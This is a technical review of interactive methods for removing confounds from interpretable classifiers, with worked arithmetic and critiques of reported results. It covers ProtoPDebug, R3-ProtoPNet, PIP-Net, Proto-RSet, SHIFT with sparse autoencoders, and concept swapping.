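To test feedback on natural confounds, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for bird species that a network identifies partly by background. They trained one ProtoPNet on whole photographs and another on the birds alone, then tested both on photographs with the backgrounds swapped between species. They kept the 20 species with the largest gap in F1 and corrected the five worst. The results therefore show how much feedback can help badly confounded classes, and it would help an average class less.

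The first version of the paper, from May 2022, mentions no outside reviewers, so the researchers presumably gave the verdicts themselves. For the 2023 conference version, they recruited native English speakers without special training through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. A new group of ten people reviewed the patches in each round.

| Species | F1 without correction | F1 in the 2022 version | F1 with lay reviewers, 2023 |
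|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The 2022 paper reports a mean gain of 0.08, but the mean calculated from its table rows is about 0.06. With lay reviewers the mean gain was 0.13, and about four fifths of it came from the flycatcher and the violetear. The scores have no error bars, so we can't safely conclude that lay reviewers are better than researchers.

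Mean attribution precision rose from 0.68 to 0.88 in the first version and to 0.90 in the second, but F1 did not always rise with it. For the seaside sparrow in the 2023 version, attribution precision rose from 0.79 to 0.95 while F1 rose by only 0.01. After the corrections, the sparrow's prototypes lay on the bird, but apparently not on features that distinguish it from other birds.

The participants only had to say whether the highlight covered some part of the bird or just background. They took six seconds per image on average and agreed with each other 96% of the time. Some of that agreement may reflect the bonus they were offered for matching the other participants' answers. A patch counted as a confound if at least 80% of the group called it background.

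| Round | Patches shown | Background | Bird | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| 2 | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| 3 | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

The number of background patches fell quickly, but some of those in the later rounds were new. After the participants rejected the first set of confounds, the network began to use the sea to recognise one of the species. In the 2022 version, a prototype moved to a chain after the reviewer rejected tree branches. Bontempelli and colleagues report that rejected confounds did not return "in most cases", which implies that some did. One round of corrections therefore isn't enough, and a reviewer should check all the prototypes again, including those that were fine before.

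The loop ended with three background patches remaining. A prototype passed if its most activated image was clean, even if the highlight fell on background in one of the others. That may be acceptable for birds, but a hospital would want a stricter rule, because a stamp that appears on only a few X-rays might not be in the top image.

At six seconds per patch, one person could have reviewed all three rounds in about 25 minutes. But the review covers only ten prototypes, and the full bird classifier has 2,000.

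### COVID X-rays

The experiment closest to medicine used chest X-rays of people with COVID-19 and people without any disease. DeGrave and colleagues had shown that networks trained on these images rely heavily on annotations and on traces of how the image was taken. Bontempelli and colleagues trained on 7,390 negative and 250 positive images from two collections, and tested on 1,147 negative and 597 positive images from two others. Because the sources differ, a confound that helps in training is unlikely to help in the test.

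The researchers gave the feedback themselves, without a radiologist, because the bird reviewers had agreed so well. They marked only obvious confounds such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body. After three rounds of corrections, F1 on the test images had risen from 0.26 to 0.54.

The paper does not specify which F1 score it reports, but macro F1, which averages the scores of the two classes, fits the reported starting point much better than F1 for the positive class. A classifier that labels every test image positive has a precision of 34% (597/1,744) and a recall of 100%, so its positive-class F1 is 0.51, far above that starting point.

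| Rule | F1, positive class | F1, negative class | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every image positive | 0.51 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Call every image negative | 0 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Toss a coin | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The first row matches the uncorrected network's score of 0.26. Bontempelli and colleagues report that this network predicted COVID too often, which is odd because 97% of its training images were negative. It may have learnt to recognise negative images by features of the collection most of them came from, which were missing from the test images.

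If the figure is macro F1, the network labelled nearly everyone as infected before the corrections and scored 0.54 after them, slightly better than the score of about 0.49 expected from a coin toss. This is a real improvement, since the network no longer mislabels almost every healthy person, but it is still nowhere near usable for diagnosis. The corrections removed irrelevant features, but nobody with medical training told the network which parts of the lungs mattered. Bontempelli and colleagues expect that a specialist's feedback would improve it further.

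The "keep" verdicts seem to have helped here. When the researchers repeated the last two rounds without the remembering loss, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 after the first of these rounds, and 0.40 instead of 0.54 after the second. When nearly every prototype is confounded, forbidding patches leaves the network with few usable prototypes, and the kept patches give it examples to learn from. These figures also lack error bars, and the team changed several loss weights between rounds, so some of the improvement over the original network may be due to tuning.

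### Ratings and a reward model

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) asked people for ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which cannot show that one prototype is slightly better than another. They then trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict these ratings, so that it could score matches no person had seen. They borrowed the idea for their method, R3-ProtoPNet, from chatbot training, where developers use people's preferences in a similar way.

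Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 700 pairs, each a photograph and a prototype's heat map on it. They gave a base score from 1 to 5 for how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird, and could adjust it by one point if the body part was especially characteristic or uninformative. Each pair's final score was the average of six workers' ratings.

Li and colleagues used 500 of the pairs for training. They compared each with the others and dropped comparisons whose scores differed by less than half a point, which left about 49,000 examples of a better and a worse match. The reward model assigns each match a reward r between 0 and 1, and training fits the rewards to the workers' preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula:

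P(A is better than B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

For instance, if A has a reward of 0.8 and the other match has 0.3, the model gives A a 62% chance of being the better match. It ranked the better match first in 90.1% of comparisons from the other 200 pairs. These comparisons left out near-ties, which made them easier than judging any two matches. About 300 rated pairs would have given similar results.

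The correction has three stages. The first, reweighing, moves prototypes slightly. For each prototype with a low average reward, it takes the closest patch in each training image of the class and maximises the sum of r / (100d² + 1), where r is the reward for the match and d² is the squared distance between patch and prototype. At the same distance, a match with a reward of 0.8 attracts the prototype four times as strongly as one with 0.2. This helps mediocre prototypes but not the worst ones. If a prototype sits on the background, its closest patches are background too, so no better patch is nearby to attract it.

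Reselection replaces the worst prototypes. The software draws random patches from random training images of the same class until it finds a patch whose average reward is above a threshold and that no other prototype uses. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each encoder.

The prototypes are now in better places, but the rest of the network no longer fits them, so the last stage retrains the model with ProtoPNet's original loss. The table shows test accuracy on the 200 bird species at each point, and attribution precision before and after the whole procedure, both in per cent.

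| Encoder (prototypes per class) | Accuracy before | After moving and replacing prototypes | After retraining | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (5) | 76.3 | 62.8 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| VGG-19 (10) | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 (10) | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 (10) | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 71.5 | 83.5 |
| DenseNet-121 (10) | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 89.4 |
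| DenseNet-161 (10) | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

Accuracy fell by 14 to 27 percentage points when the prototypes moved, then recovered, and ended slightly higher than before in five of the six cases. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no lasting trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The table supports this for birds, but it compares the corrected network with the network before correction, so some of the small gain could come from the extra training.

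Surprisingly, precision held up in the last stage. The original loss does not include the ratings, so the prototypes could have returned to the background. Precision fell during retraining in two of the six networks, but by about one percentage point at most. However, natural backgrounds are fairly weak clues to a bird's species. A hospital stamp that nearly determines the label would draw prototypes back much more strongly, and I would not expect the corrections to survive retraining without something like the forgetting loss.

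Li and colleagues also report that the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but this is weak evidence because the same reward model had selected the prototypes. Any feature that the model wrongly scores highly would raise the average. Attribution precision is a more independent check, but it measures much the same quality as the workers' ratings, since the workers were mainly told to score the overlap with the bird. Outlines of the birds already exist for this data set, so software could have computed a large part of what the workers supplied. Ratings would be more useful where no outlines exist, or where reviewers judge more than location.

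Each rating also concerns only one photograph, so a prototype that matches heads in some photographs and wings in others can score well on all of them. Several highly rated prototypes also converged on the same part of the bird. Li and colleagues warn more generally that a network may use features, such as texture or contrast, that confuse people but are valid and helpful, and ratings would penalise these.

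### Confounds that survive retraining

All three forms of feedback assume that a confound has a specific location, but the compression traces that Hoffmann and colleagues added to bird photographs do not. A mask around the bird would leave traces inside the permitted area, and a worker would give five points to a heat map centred on the head. A verdict could even do harm. If someone who suspected compression rejected the head prototype, the forgetting loss would push the network away from a cut-out of a bird's head, which is a good feature.

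Some prototypes also mix a useful feature with a useless one, so neither "forget" nor "keep" is the right response. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) criticises earlier designs for offering no way to correct such a prototype, and uses people's feedback to make it match how they understand it.

Even after a reviewer has located a confound, it can come back when the classifier is retrained. The forgetting loss works only while it is part of training, so whoever maintains the classifier has to keep the forbidden patches and use them in every retraining. The patches are best stored as images, as in ProtoPDebug's code, because a new encoder would turn the same patch into a different vector.

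The forgetting loss is also only a penalty that training weighs against the other loss terms, so a prototype that is useful enough for classification can remain close to a forbidden patch. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) applied one user's feedback with two methods. ProtoPDebug left 21 confounded prototypes, while a method that can guarantee the removal of any prototype the user identifies left 7.

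## Removing or requiring prototypes without retraining the network

Retraining can take hours and doesn't always follow the reviewer's feedback. ProtoPDebug, for example, left 21 confounded prototypes in place. An alternative is to change only the final weights and leave the encoder and prototypes as they are. If a rejected prototype's final weights are all set to zero, it can't affect any prediction. The difficulty is keeping the classifier accurate without that prototype.

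### Setting the weights to zero

PIP-Net is a part-prototype network whose final layer adds points to a class for each prototype found in an image. If the network finds no relevant prototype, every class scores zero and it abstains. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) tried correcting this network by setting the weights of bad prototypes to zero and changing nothing else.

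Nauta and colleagues' first case was the skin-lesion confound described earlier, the coloured patches that appear in about half of the benign photographs. They counted 43 prototypes that responded to patches. The feedback was simulated, with software instead of a clinician picking out these prototypes. The software compared each prototype's matches with masks of the known patches and flagged the prototype if at least 20% of its matches overlapped a patch. The table shows the percentage of test images the network classified correctly before and after the correction.

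| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a coloured patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Malignant, as photographed | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |

Before the correction, pasting a patch into a photograph of a malignant lesion usually made the network classify it as benign. Afterwards, the patch made little difference. Accuracy hardly fell on photographs of benign lesions with patches, although the average number of relevant prototypes in each dropped from 13.6 to 2.6. The network had learnt other signs of a benign lesion and could still classify these photographs correctly from them.

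The correction also affected photographs without patches (the middle two rows), lowering accuracy on the benign ones and raising it on the malignant ones. The 20% rule probably removed some prototypes that also responded to ordinary skin, which lowered the "benign" score across all the photographs. The corrected network was still far from safe, because it missed about 31% of the malignant lesions.

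In the second case, which used hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital, Nauta and colleagues noticed that 20 of the 42 prototypes for "fracture" activated only on one view, which staff take in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Such patients often have a broken hip, so the view alone predicts a fracture. After the researchers set the weights of these prototypes to zero, the network abstained on roughly half of the images with this view, because it had relied only on the view to label them.

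The corrected network gives no answer in many of the cases where one would be most useful, because these patients are especially likely to have a fracture. Abstaining is still better than guessing, and a radiologist would know to read those X-rays without help. Nauta and colleagues suggest refitting the final weights after removing a prototype, but they did not try it.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net, when later trained on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays with 14 labels, made meaningful predictions for only two labels, "No Finding" and "Support Devices". The paper gives an AUROC of zero for the other 12. AUROC is the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. A network that gave every image the same score would get 0.5, so the zeros probably record a failed training run rather than measured accuracy. One possible reason is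 that a chest X-ray can have several labels at once, whereas each of Nauta and colleagues' data sets had only two classes.

### Finding every acceptable set of weights

Setting one weight to zero leaves the others at values that suited the original prototypes. Proto-RSet, the method presented in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, readjusts them within seconds. It fixes the encoder and prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet, then describes all the final-layer weights that keep the training loss below a chosen limit. All models of a given kind that meet such a limit form a Rashomon set. In most experiments, the limit was 1.1 times the lowest loss that any final-layer weights could reach.

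With everything else fixed, finding the best final weights w* is an ordinary logistic regression. The loss has its minimum at w* and curves upwards around it like a bowl, so a quadratic formula approximates it well nearby:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights change, individually and in pairs. The weights that keep this approximate loss below the limit form an ellipsoid centred on w*.

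All classifiers that ignore prototype j lie on the plane where its weight is zero. Removing the prototype therefore means keeping only the part of the ellipsoid of acceptable classifiers that lies on that plane. This part is itself an ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, so the reviewer can remove further prototypes in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no acceptable classifier exists without that prototype, and the software warns the reviewer.

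An invented example with two prototypes of one class shows the arithmetic. The best weights are 0.4 and 0.5, the best loss is 0.30, and the limit is 0.32. The Hessian is [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]]. If a is the change in the first weight and b the change in the second, the formula becomes:

loss ≈ 0.30 + ½ (0.5a² + 0.8ab + 0.5b²)

| Final weights | First weight | Second weight | Loss | Below the limit? |
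|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Yes |
| First set to zero, second unchanged | 0 | 0.5 | 0.34 | No |
| First set to zero, second readjusted | 0 | 0.82 | 0.3144 | Yes |

Setting the first weight to zero pushes the loss over the limit, but raising the second weight to 0.82 brings it back under. If the first weight had started at 1.0, the lowest achievable loss without it would have been 0.39, which is over the limit, so the removal would have failed. With this Hessian and this limit, the reviewer can remove the first prototype only if its weight is below about 0.47.

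ProtoPNet's bird classifier has 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, which makes 400,000 final-layer weights and a Hessian of 160 billion numbers. Proto-RSet lets each prototype count only towards its own class, which reduces this to 2,000 weights and a Hessian of four million numbers. The paper reports that memory use falls from 5.12 terabytes to 128 megabytes, but these figures appear to be in bits. With 32-bit numbers, the two matrices would take about 640 gigabytes and 16 megabytes.

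### Where the lost weight goes

The second weight in the example could make up for the first because the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, 0.4, are nearly as large as the diagonal ones. For two prototypes of the same class, these entries are large when both activate strongly on the same training images. Proto-RSet therefore tends to shift weight to the prototypes that best replace the removed one on the training data.

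This is helpful if the removed prototype was a redundant bird's head, but if it was a hospital's stamp, the best replacement is another prototype that responds to the stamp. Suppose both prototypes in the example respond to the stamp, each with an activation of 1 on a stamped X-ray. The stamp adds 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 to the class score before the removal and 0.82 after it. The software would have removed the prototype as the reviewer asked and kept the training loss within the limit, but the stamp would still have about nine tenths of its effect.

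Shifts of this size occur in real networks. In one bird classifier, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another from the same class, although the two looked fairly different. In a classifier that recognised the least auklet, a small seabird, removing a single prototype raised one weight from 5.0 to 9.0. After each removal, a reviewer should therefore look at the prototypes whose weights grew most, and a good interface would list them.

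The warning means that the classifier can't keep its loss on the training images below the limit using only the other available prototypes. A valid sign of disease could trigger the warning, but so could a confound, and the better a confound predicts the training labels, the more likely the software is to report that its prototype can't be removed. The researchers allowed for this in their user study with pasted patches by raising the limit to 1.2 times the best loss.

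Proto-RSet guarantees a limit on the training loss, as estimated by the quadratic formula. This falls short of the guarantee of accuracy claimed in its paper, because the estimate gets less reliable as the weights move away from w*, and a low training loss does not guarantee accuracy on images from another hospital.

### Requiring a prototype

A reviewer may also want a prototype to count for more. A radiologist who recognises a well-established sign of arthritis among the prototypes could require its weight to be at least some value α. The sets of weights that meet this requirement all lie on one side of a plane, so the software searches for acceptable classifiers in the part of the ellipsoid on that side.

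In the two-prototype example, requiring a first weight of at least 0.6 lowers the second weight to 0.34 and raises the loss only to 0.3036. Requiring a first weight of at least 1.0 would raise the loss to about 0.332, which is over the limit.

A slice of an ellipsoid is no longer an ellipsoid, which complicates further editing. Proto-RSet therefore applies these requirements after all removals and solves a separate optimisation problem to find suitable weights. To test this, the researchers required up to 100 random prototypes to have at least the average non-zero weight, and test accuracy held up in every network. Setting the weights directly to that value reduced accuracy sharply, even after refitting the final layer.

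### Speed and accuracy in 18 networks

The main tests covered 18 networks, one for each combination of three sets of photographs (birds, cars and dogs) and six encoders. Tuning each combination took 72 hours of GPU time, and computing the ellipsoid then took less than 20 minutes in every case. The team then removed up to 100 random prototypes one by one, and each removal took at most a few seconds.

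Test accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. The team compared this with several simpler methods, with mixed results.

- Setting the weights to zero without further changes was instant but lowered accuracy.
- Refitting the final layer with a penalty on the removed weights did not keep them at zero, so the "removed" prototypes went on influencing predictions.
- Hard removal, which deletes the prototypes and refits all the other final weights, also preserved accuracy according to the main text, although a figure caption names the penalty method instead.

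If the main text is right, most of the accuracy comes from refitting the weights, and the ellipsoid adds speed. Even the warning doesn't strictly require the ellipsoid, because an engineer could delete the prototype, refit the weights and compare the new training loss with the limit. This would also avoid the approximation error. But a reviewer who has to wait for each refit will try far fewer changes.

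These results look more favourable than Bontempelli and colleagues' warning about refitting only the final weights would suggest. The difference is probably due to which prototypes were removed. The 18 networks had 8 to 16 prototypes per class, so 100 random removals took less than one prototype from each class on average. In Bontempelli and colleagues' example, both prototypes of one species had to be removed, and no choice of final weights can make up for that.

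### Lay reviewers and coloured squares

The pasted patches in the user study were coloured squares. Each of 100 bird species had its own colour, and the other 100 species had no squares. The team asked people on Prolific to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square, as quickly as possible.

The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished. To be included, a participant had to find at least three of the 27 clearly confounded prototypes and could remove at most two that came from photographs without a square. The results therefore describe people who had already shown that they could do the task. Some of the others may have been careless, but two in five failed even though the confound was a bright square they had been told about.

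The remaining 31 participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, three times the researchers' own count of 27. The researchers had counted strictly, and participants also removed some prototypes that had nothing to do with the squares. The number varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.6. The team then applied each participant's choices with four methods.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points, ± standard deviation) |
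|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Final layer refitted with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet needed about one forty-fifth of the computing time of ProtoPDebug, for which computation was the bottleneck. A Proto-RSet session took 33.6 minutes on average, nearly all of which participants spent looking at prototypes.

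Removing the network's square prototypes lowered its accuracy by half a point on the validation photographs, which had no squares. There was probably little to gain, since a prototype for an orange square should have little effect on a photograph without one, and removing it doesn't improve the remaining prototypes. ProtoPDebug does retrain the prototypes, and its results varied enormously, so some participants' feedback must have helped a good deal and some must have done serious harm.

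To show that removing prototypes helps, the study would have needed photographs with squares on the wrong species, much like the malignant lesions into which Nauta and colleagues pasted patches. It does show that Proto-RSet reliably removes the prototypes that participants reject. The seven confounded prototypes left after one participant's feedback were all ones the participant had overlooked.

### A skin-lesion classifier with one stubborn prototype

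The same team also tried Proto-RSet on HAM10000, a collection of 11,720 photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. The researchers, who describe themselves as non-experts in this field, judged that ten of their classifier's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another.

They removed nine of the classifier's 21 prototypes without difficulty, leaving 12. Test accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%. The gain is too small to mean much without error bars, but a dermatologist can check 12 prototypes more easily than 21.

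The software reported that the tenth prototype, which seemed to be confounded, could not be removed. To check this, the researchers removed it by hand and repeated the other removals. Test accuracy fell to 57.9%, which confirmed the software's report but also meant that the classifier depended heavily on a prototype they distrusted.

The researchers solved this by adding more candidate prototypes. The software picked 25 random patches from the training photographs. Nine of these showed mainly background, so the researchers rejected them, along with all ten of the original prototypes they had suspected. The remaining 27 prototypes gave the same accuracy as the original 21.

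The tenth prototype had therefore been indispensable only because nothing else in the collection could serve the same function. This is encouraging, but the new prototypes came from the same photographs and encoder. They might have captured the same confound in a form the researchers did not recognise, and no dermatologist checked for this.

### Removing features from a language model

The same kind of editing works on classifiers without prototypes, provided someone can first break their internal activations into parts that people understand. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of learnt directions, called features, with most of the weights equal to zero. A feature resembles an unnamed concept, and a person has to work out what it stands for from the inputs that activate it.

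In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to correct a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses using their biographies. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly and the training data could not show that profession was the intended answer.

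Their method, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Software estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy and keeps those with a large effect. Here there were 67.
2. A person examines the text that most activates each feature, and the words that become more or less likely without it, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. The software sets the irrelevant features to zero.
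4. Optionally, the classifier trains further on the original data.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of these four groups whose profession the classifier predicts least accurately.

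| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features selected with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The reviewers' choices, made without gender labels, did as well overall as a selection made with them, and better for the worst group. Further training on the biased biographies did not bring the confound back, and the worst group gained another 13 points. The 55 features were presumably still at zero, so unlike a ProtoPNet after a deletion, the classifier had little left from which to relearn the confound.

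The result has limits. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the confound, although they present SHIFT as a method for confounds that nobody has anticipated. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a reviewer can't inspect or remove a confound hidden there. But using features clearly mattered, because when the team tried to judge individual neurons instead, they could make sense of almost none and gave up.

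### From human judges to automatic ones

Later work on SHIFT has mostly replaced the human reviewer with software. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model judged whether features were interpretable, and the scores with and without its judgments correlated at 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025) dropped the language model from its scoring and selected features by their measured influence on the confounded prediction. This made SHIFT a standard test, and *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses it on models with up to two billion parameters.

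The test now measures how well an autoencoder separates gender from profession. That is useful to people who build autoencoders, but it doesn't measure whether a reviewer would pick the right features. Selecting features this way also requires labels for the confound, and a hospital won't have labels for a confound it hasn't noticed.

The same is true of *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which applies the idea to images. The software sorts the training images by whether they contain the confound, then zeroes every feature that is clearly more active when the confound is present.

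A reviewer would probably have to find and reject many image features to change a classifier's output much. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an aircraft classifier one at a time. Suppressing a feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, and suppressing it only where it was most active lowered the score by 0.007. The paper concludes that the classifier spreads its evidence over several features and locations. Nauta and colleagues' 43 patch prototypes and the biography classifier's 55 features fit this pattern, so rejecting only the most obvious prototype or feature may change very little.

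The reviewer's verdicts may also fail to carry over to a new autoencoder. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders, differing only in their random starting point, on the same layer of an image encoder and paired their most similar features. Li then removed the two features in each pair separately and compared the effects on the encoder's output. The effects were close in 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. Anyone who retrains the autoencoder should therefore recheck each old verdict. Comparing what the two features add at the edited layer is a first check that takes little compute, and it wrongly predicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs in the main test.

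This line of work is only beginning in medicine. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found features that a language model could describe in words. Ten of these features recovered up to 87.8% of the original encoder's performance on later tasks. A radiologist could review a list that short, though the descriptions need the same caution as automatic names for prototypes.

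Removing a direction from the activations doesn't always remove the information. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested such removals on bird photographs in which the background perfectly predicted the label. A more complex detector could sometimes still recover the background from how the remaining activations varied together. Their method lets the network keep representing the background but adds a training penalty whenever the background influences the output. They report that this reached the highest worst-group accuracy possible in their setting, both on the bird photographs and on confounded chest X-rays, where software searched the features for the confound. However, it requires another round of training, which the methods in this section are meant to avoid.

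## Renaming, separating and adding concepts

When a prototype mixes a useful feature with an irrelevant one, such as a bird's wing with the branch behind it, a reviewer would want to split it in two. Researchers working on disentanglement try to prevent such mixtures by making separate parts of a network's internal representation correspond to separate properties. If one part holds only an object's colour and another only its shape, a person can correct one without changing the other.

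Several methods separate the concepts a model learns. Concept Whitening, described in Gupta and Narayanan's survey, removes the correlations between a layer's outputs and aligns each concept with its own direction. The Interactive Concept Swapping Network of Stammer and colleagues gives each property its own set of slots.

### How the network separates colour from shape

Each of the network's training images shows one flat circle, triangle, square or pentagon on a plain background. The shapes come in four colours and two sizes, which makes 32 combinations, and each colour comes in many shades. The network processes an image in five steps.

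1. An encoder turns the image into 512 numbers that mix all its properties.
2. Three read-outs, for colour, shape and size, each extract 128 numbers from this mixture.
3. Each read-out has a codebook of six slots. A slot is a learnt vector, like a prototype, but no training image supplies it. The network compares the read-out with its six slots and converts the results into scores that add up to 1.
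4. A softmax sharpens the scores until one slot holds nearly all the weight.
5. A decoder redraws the image from the 18 sharpened scores alone.

The sharpening in the fourth step depends on a temperature τ. For a slot k with score s_k, the code is:

code_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_i exp(s_i/τ)

The table shows what this does to three slots with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Temperature | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
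|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the formula makes the scores more even. Stammer and colleagues start training at a temperature of 2, so that all slots can still change, and lower it in steps to 0.00001 over 8,000 passes through the data. They found that lowering it too early can cause the network to assign properties to slots poorly.

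These five steps don't ensure that the colour read-out extracts only colour. For that, Stammer and colleagues train the network on pairs of images that share one or two properties, for example a large light-blue circle and a small dark-blue square. The pair is labelled as sharing a colour, but the label doesn't specify blue. The network encodes both images, swaps their colour codes, and redraws each image from its altered code. If the circle's colour code also contained information about roundness, the redrawn square would come out wrong.

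The training loss is the squared difference between the pixels of each image and its redrawn version, averaged over N pairs:

L = (1/2N) Σ [(x − x̂)² + (x′ − x̂′)²]

Here x and x′ are the two images of a pair, and x̂ and x̂′ are the decoder's reconstructions. Because the swapped codes must work for both images, the colour code keeps only what the two colours have in common. The exact shade is lost, so the decoder produces a typical blue.

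Swapping is essential to this design. When Stammer and colleagues averaged the paired codes instead, a simple classifier identified the combination of properties from the code only 69% of the time, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between training runs.

### Correcting the slots

After training, the slots are only numbered. The user can look at images that share a slot, or use the decoder to draw its typical object, and then give the slot a name such as "blue". Renaming changes only this text, while the other corrections change the network through further training.

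| Correction | What the user supplies | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a surplus slot | The slot's number | Pushes the slot's value towards 0 on every image |
| Split two shapes that share a slot | Images of one of the shapes, and an empty slot | Pushes the empty slot's value towards 1 on those images |
| Add a shape | Images of the new shape, and an empty slot | Does the same, while keeping the codes of old images as they were |
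| Add a category | New pairs of images that share the new property | Trains a new read-out and codebook, and leaves the others unchanged |

Each codebook has six slots, but the data contain only four colours, four shapes and two sizes, so there are always surplus slots, and the network may spread one colour over several. To find such cases, Stammer and colleagues looked at one example of each of the 32 combinations and noted which slots each property usually activated. They then barred the network from using the slots that were rarely active. In two of the five training runs, pentagons and circles shared a slot, so the researchers assigned every pentagon to an empty one. They also raised the temperature tenfold when retraining the network with these changes, because the codes hardly change at the lowest setting.

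For the third correction, the new shape was a half-circle. Training only on half-circles could have made the network forget the older shapes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, the network also trained on old images, with a penalty for changing their codes.

The new category was white spots, which appeared on about half the objects. This kind of correction has to be planned for before training. Training a network to redraw images from colour, shape and size alone doesn't encourage it to encode spots, and a later read-out can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. Stammer and colleagues therefore included an extra read-out without slots from the start, to hold everything the three categories left out. They report that the network learnt both the half-circle and the spots.

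The main test used 5,000 training pairs and 2,000 validation images. It compared the network with several variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Stammer and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the combination of properties from each network's code. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

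| Network | Information about pairs | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | None | 89.0 | 73.9 |
| Ada-VAE | Which images form a pair | 63.4 | 74.1 |
| VAE | Pairs and the properties they share | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| VAE with discrete codes | Pairs and the properties they share | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Concept swapping, before feedback | Pairs and the properties they share | 99.92 | 99.87 |
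| Concept swapping, after feedback | Pairs and the properties they share | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Concept swapping did best, although the VAEs trained for only 2,000 passes through the data, a quarter as many as concept swapping. Accuracy was already about 99.9% before feedback, which raised it to 100%. Feedback also reduced the variation between the codes of images with the same property to nearly zero, which is unsurprising because it trains the network to use fixed slots for each property.

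The probes may also understate what feedback achieved, because splitting the slot made the code easier to read but had little effect on probe accuracy. If pentagons and circles had had identical codes in two of the five runs, a probe could have separated them only by chance, and its accuracy would have been about 75% in those runs and 90% on average. The average was 99.9%, so the codes must still have differed slightly, in a way that a classifier could detect but a person looking for the active slot would miss.

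All the feedback was simulated. Stammer and colleagues chose the corrections themselves and used the true labels to find the right images. They did not test users or measure trust.

### Rules that apply to every image

A user can write such corrections as logical rules, for example "for every image, never use this slot" or "for every image in this set, use that slot". The approach comes from *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020), where the rules specified which concepts a classifier may use.

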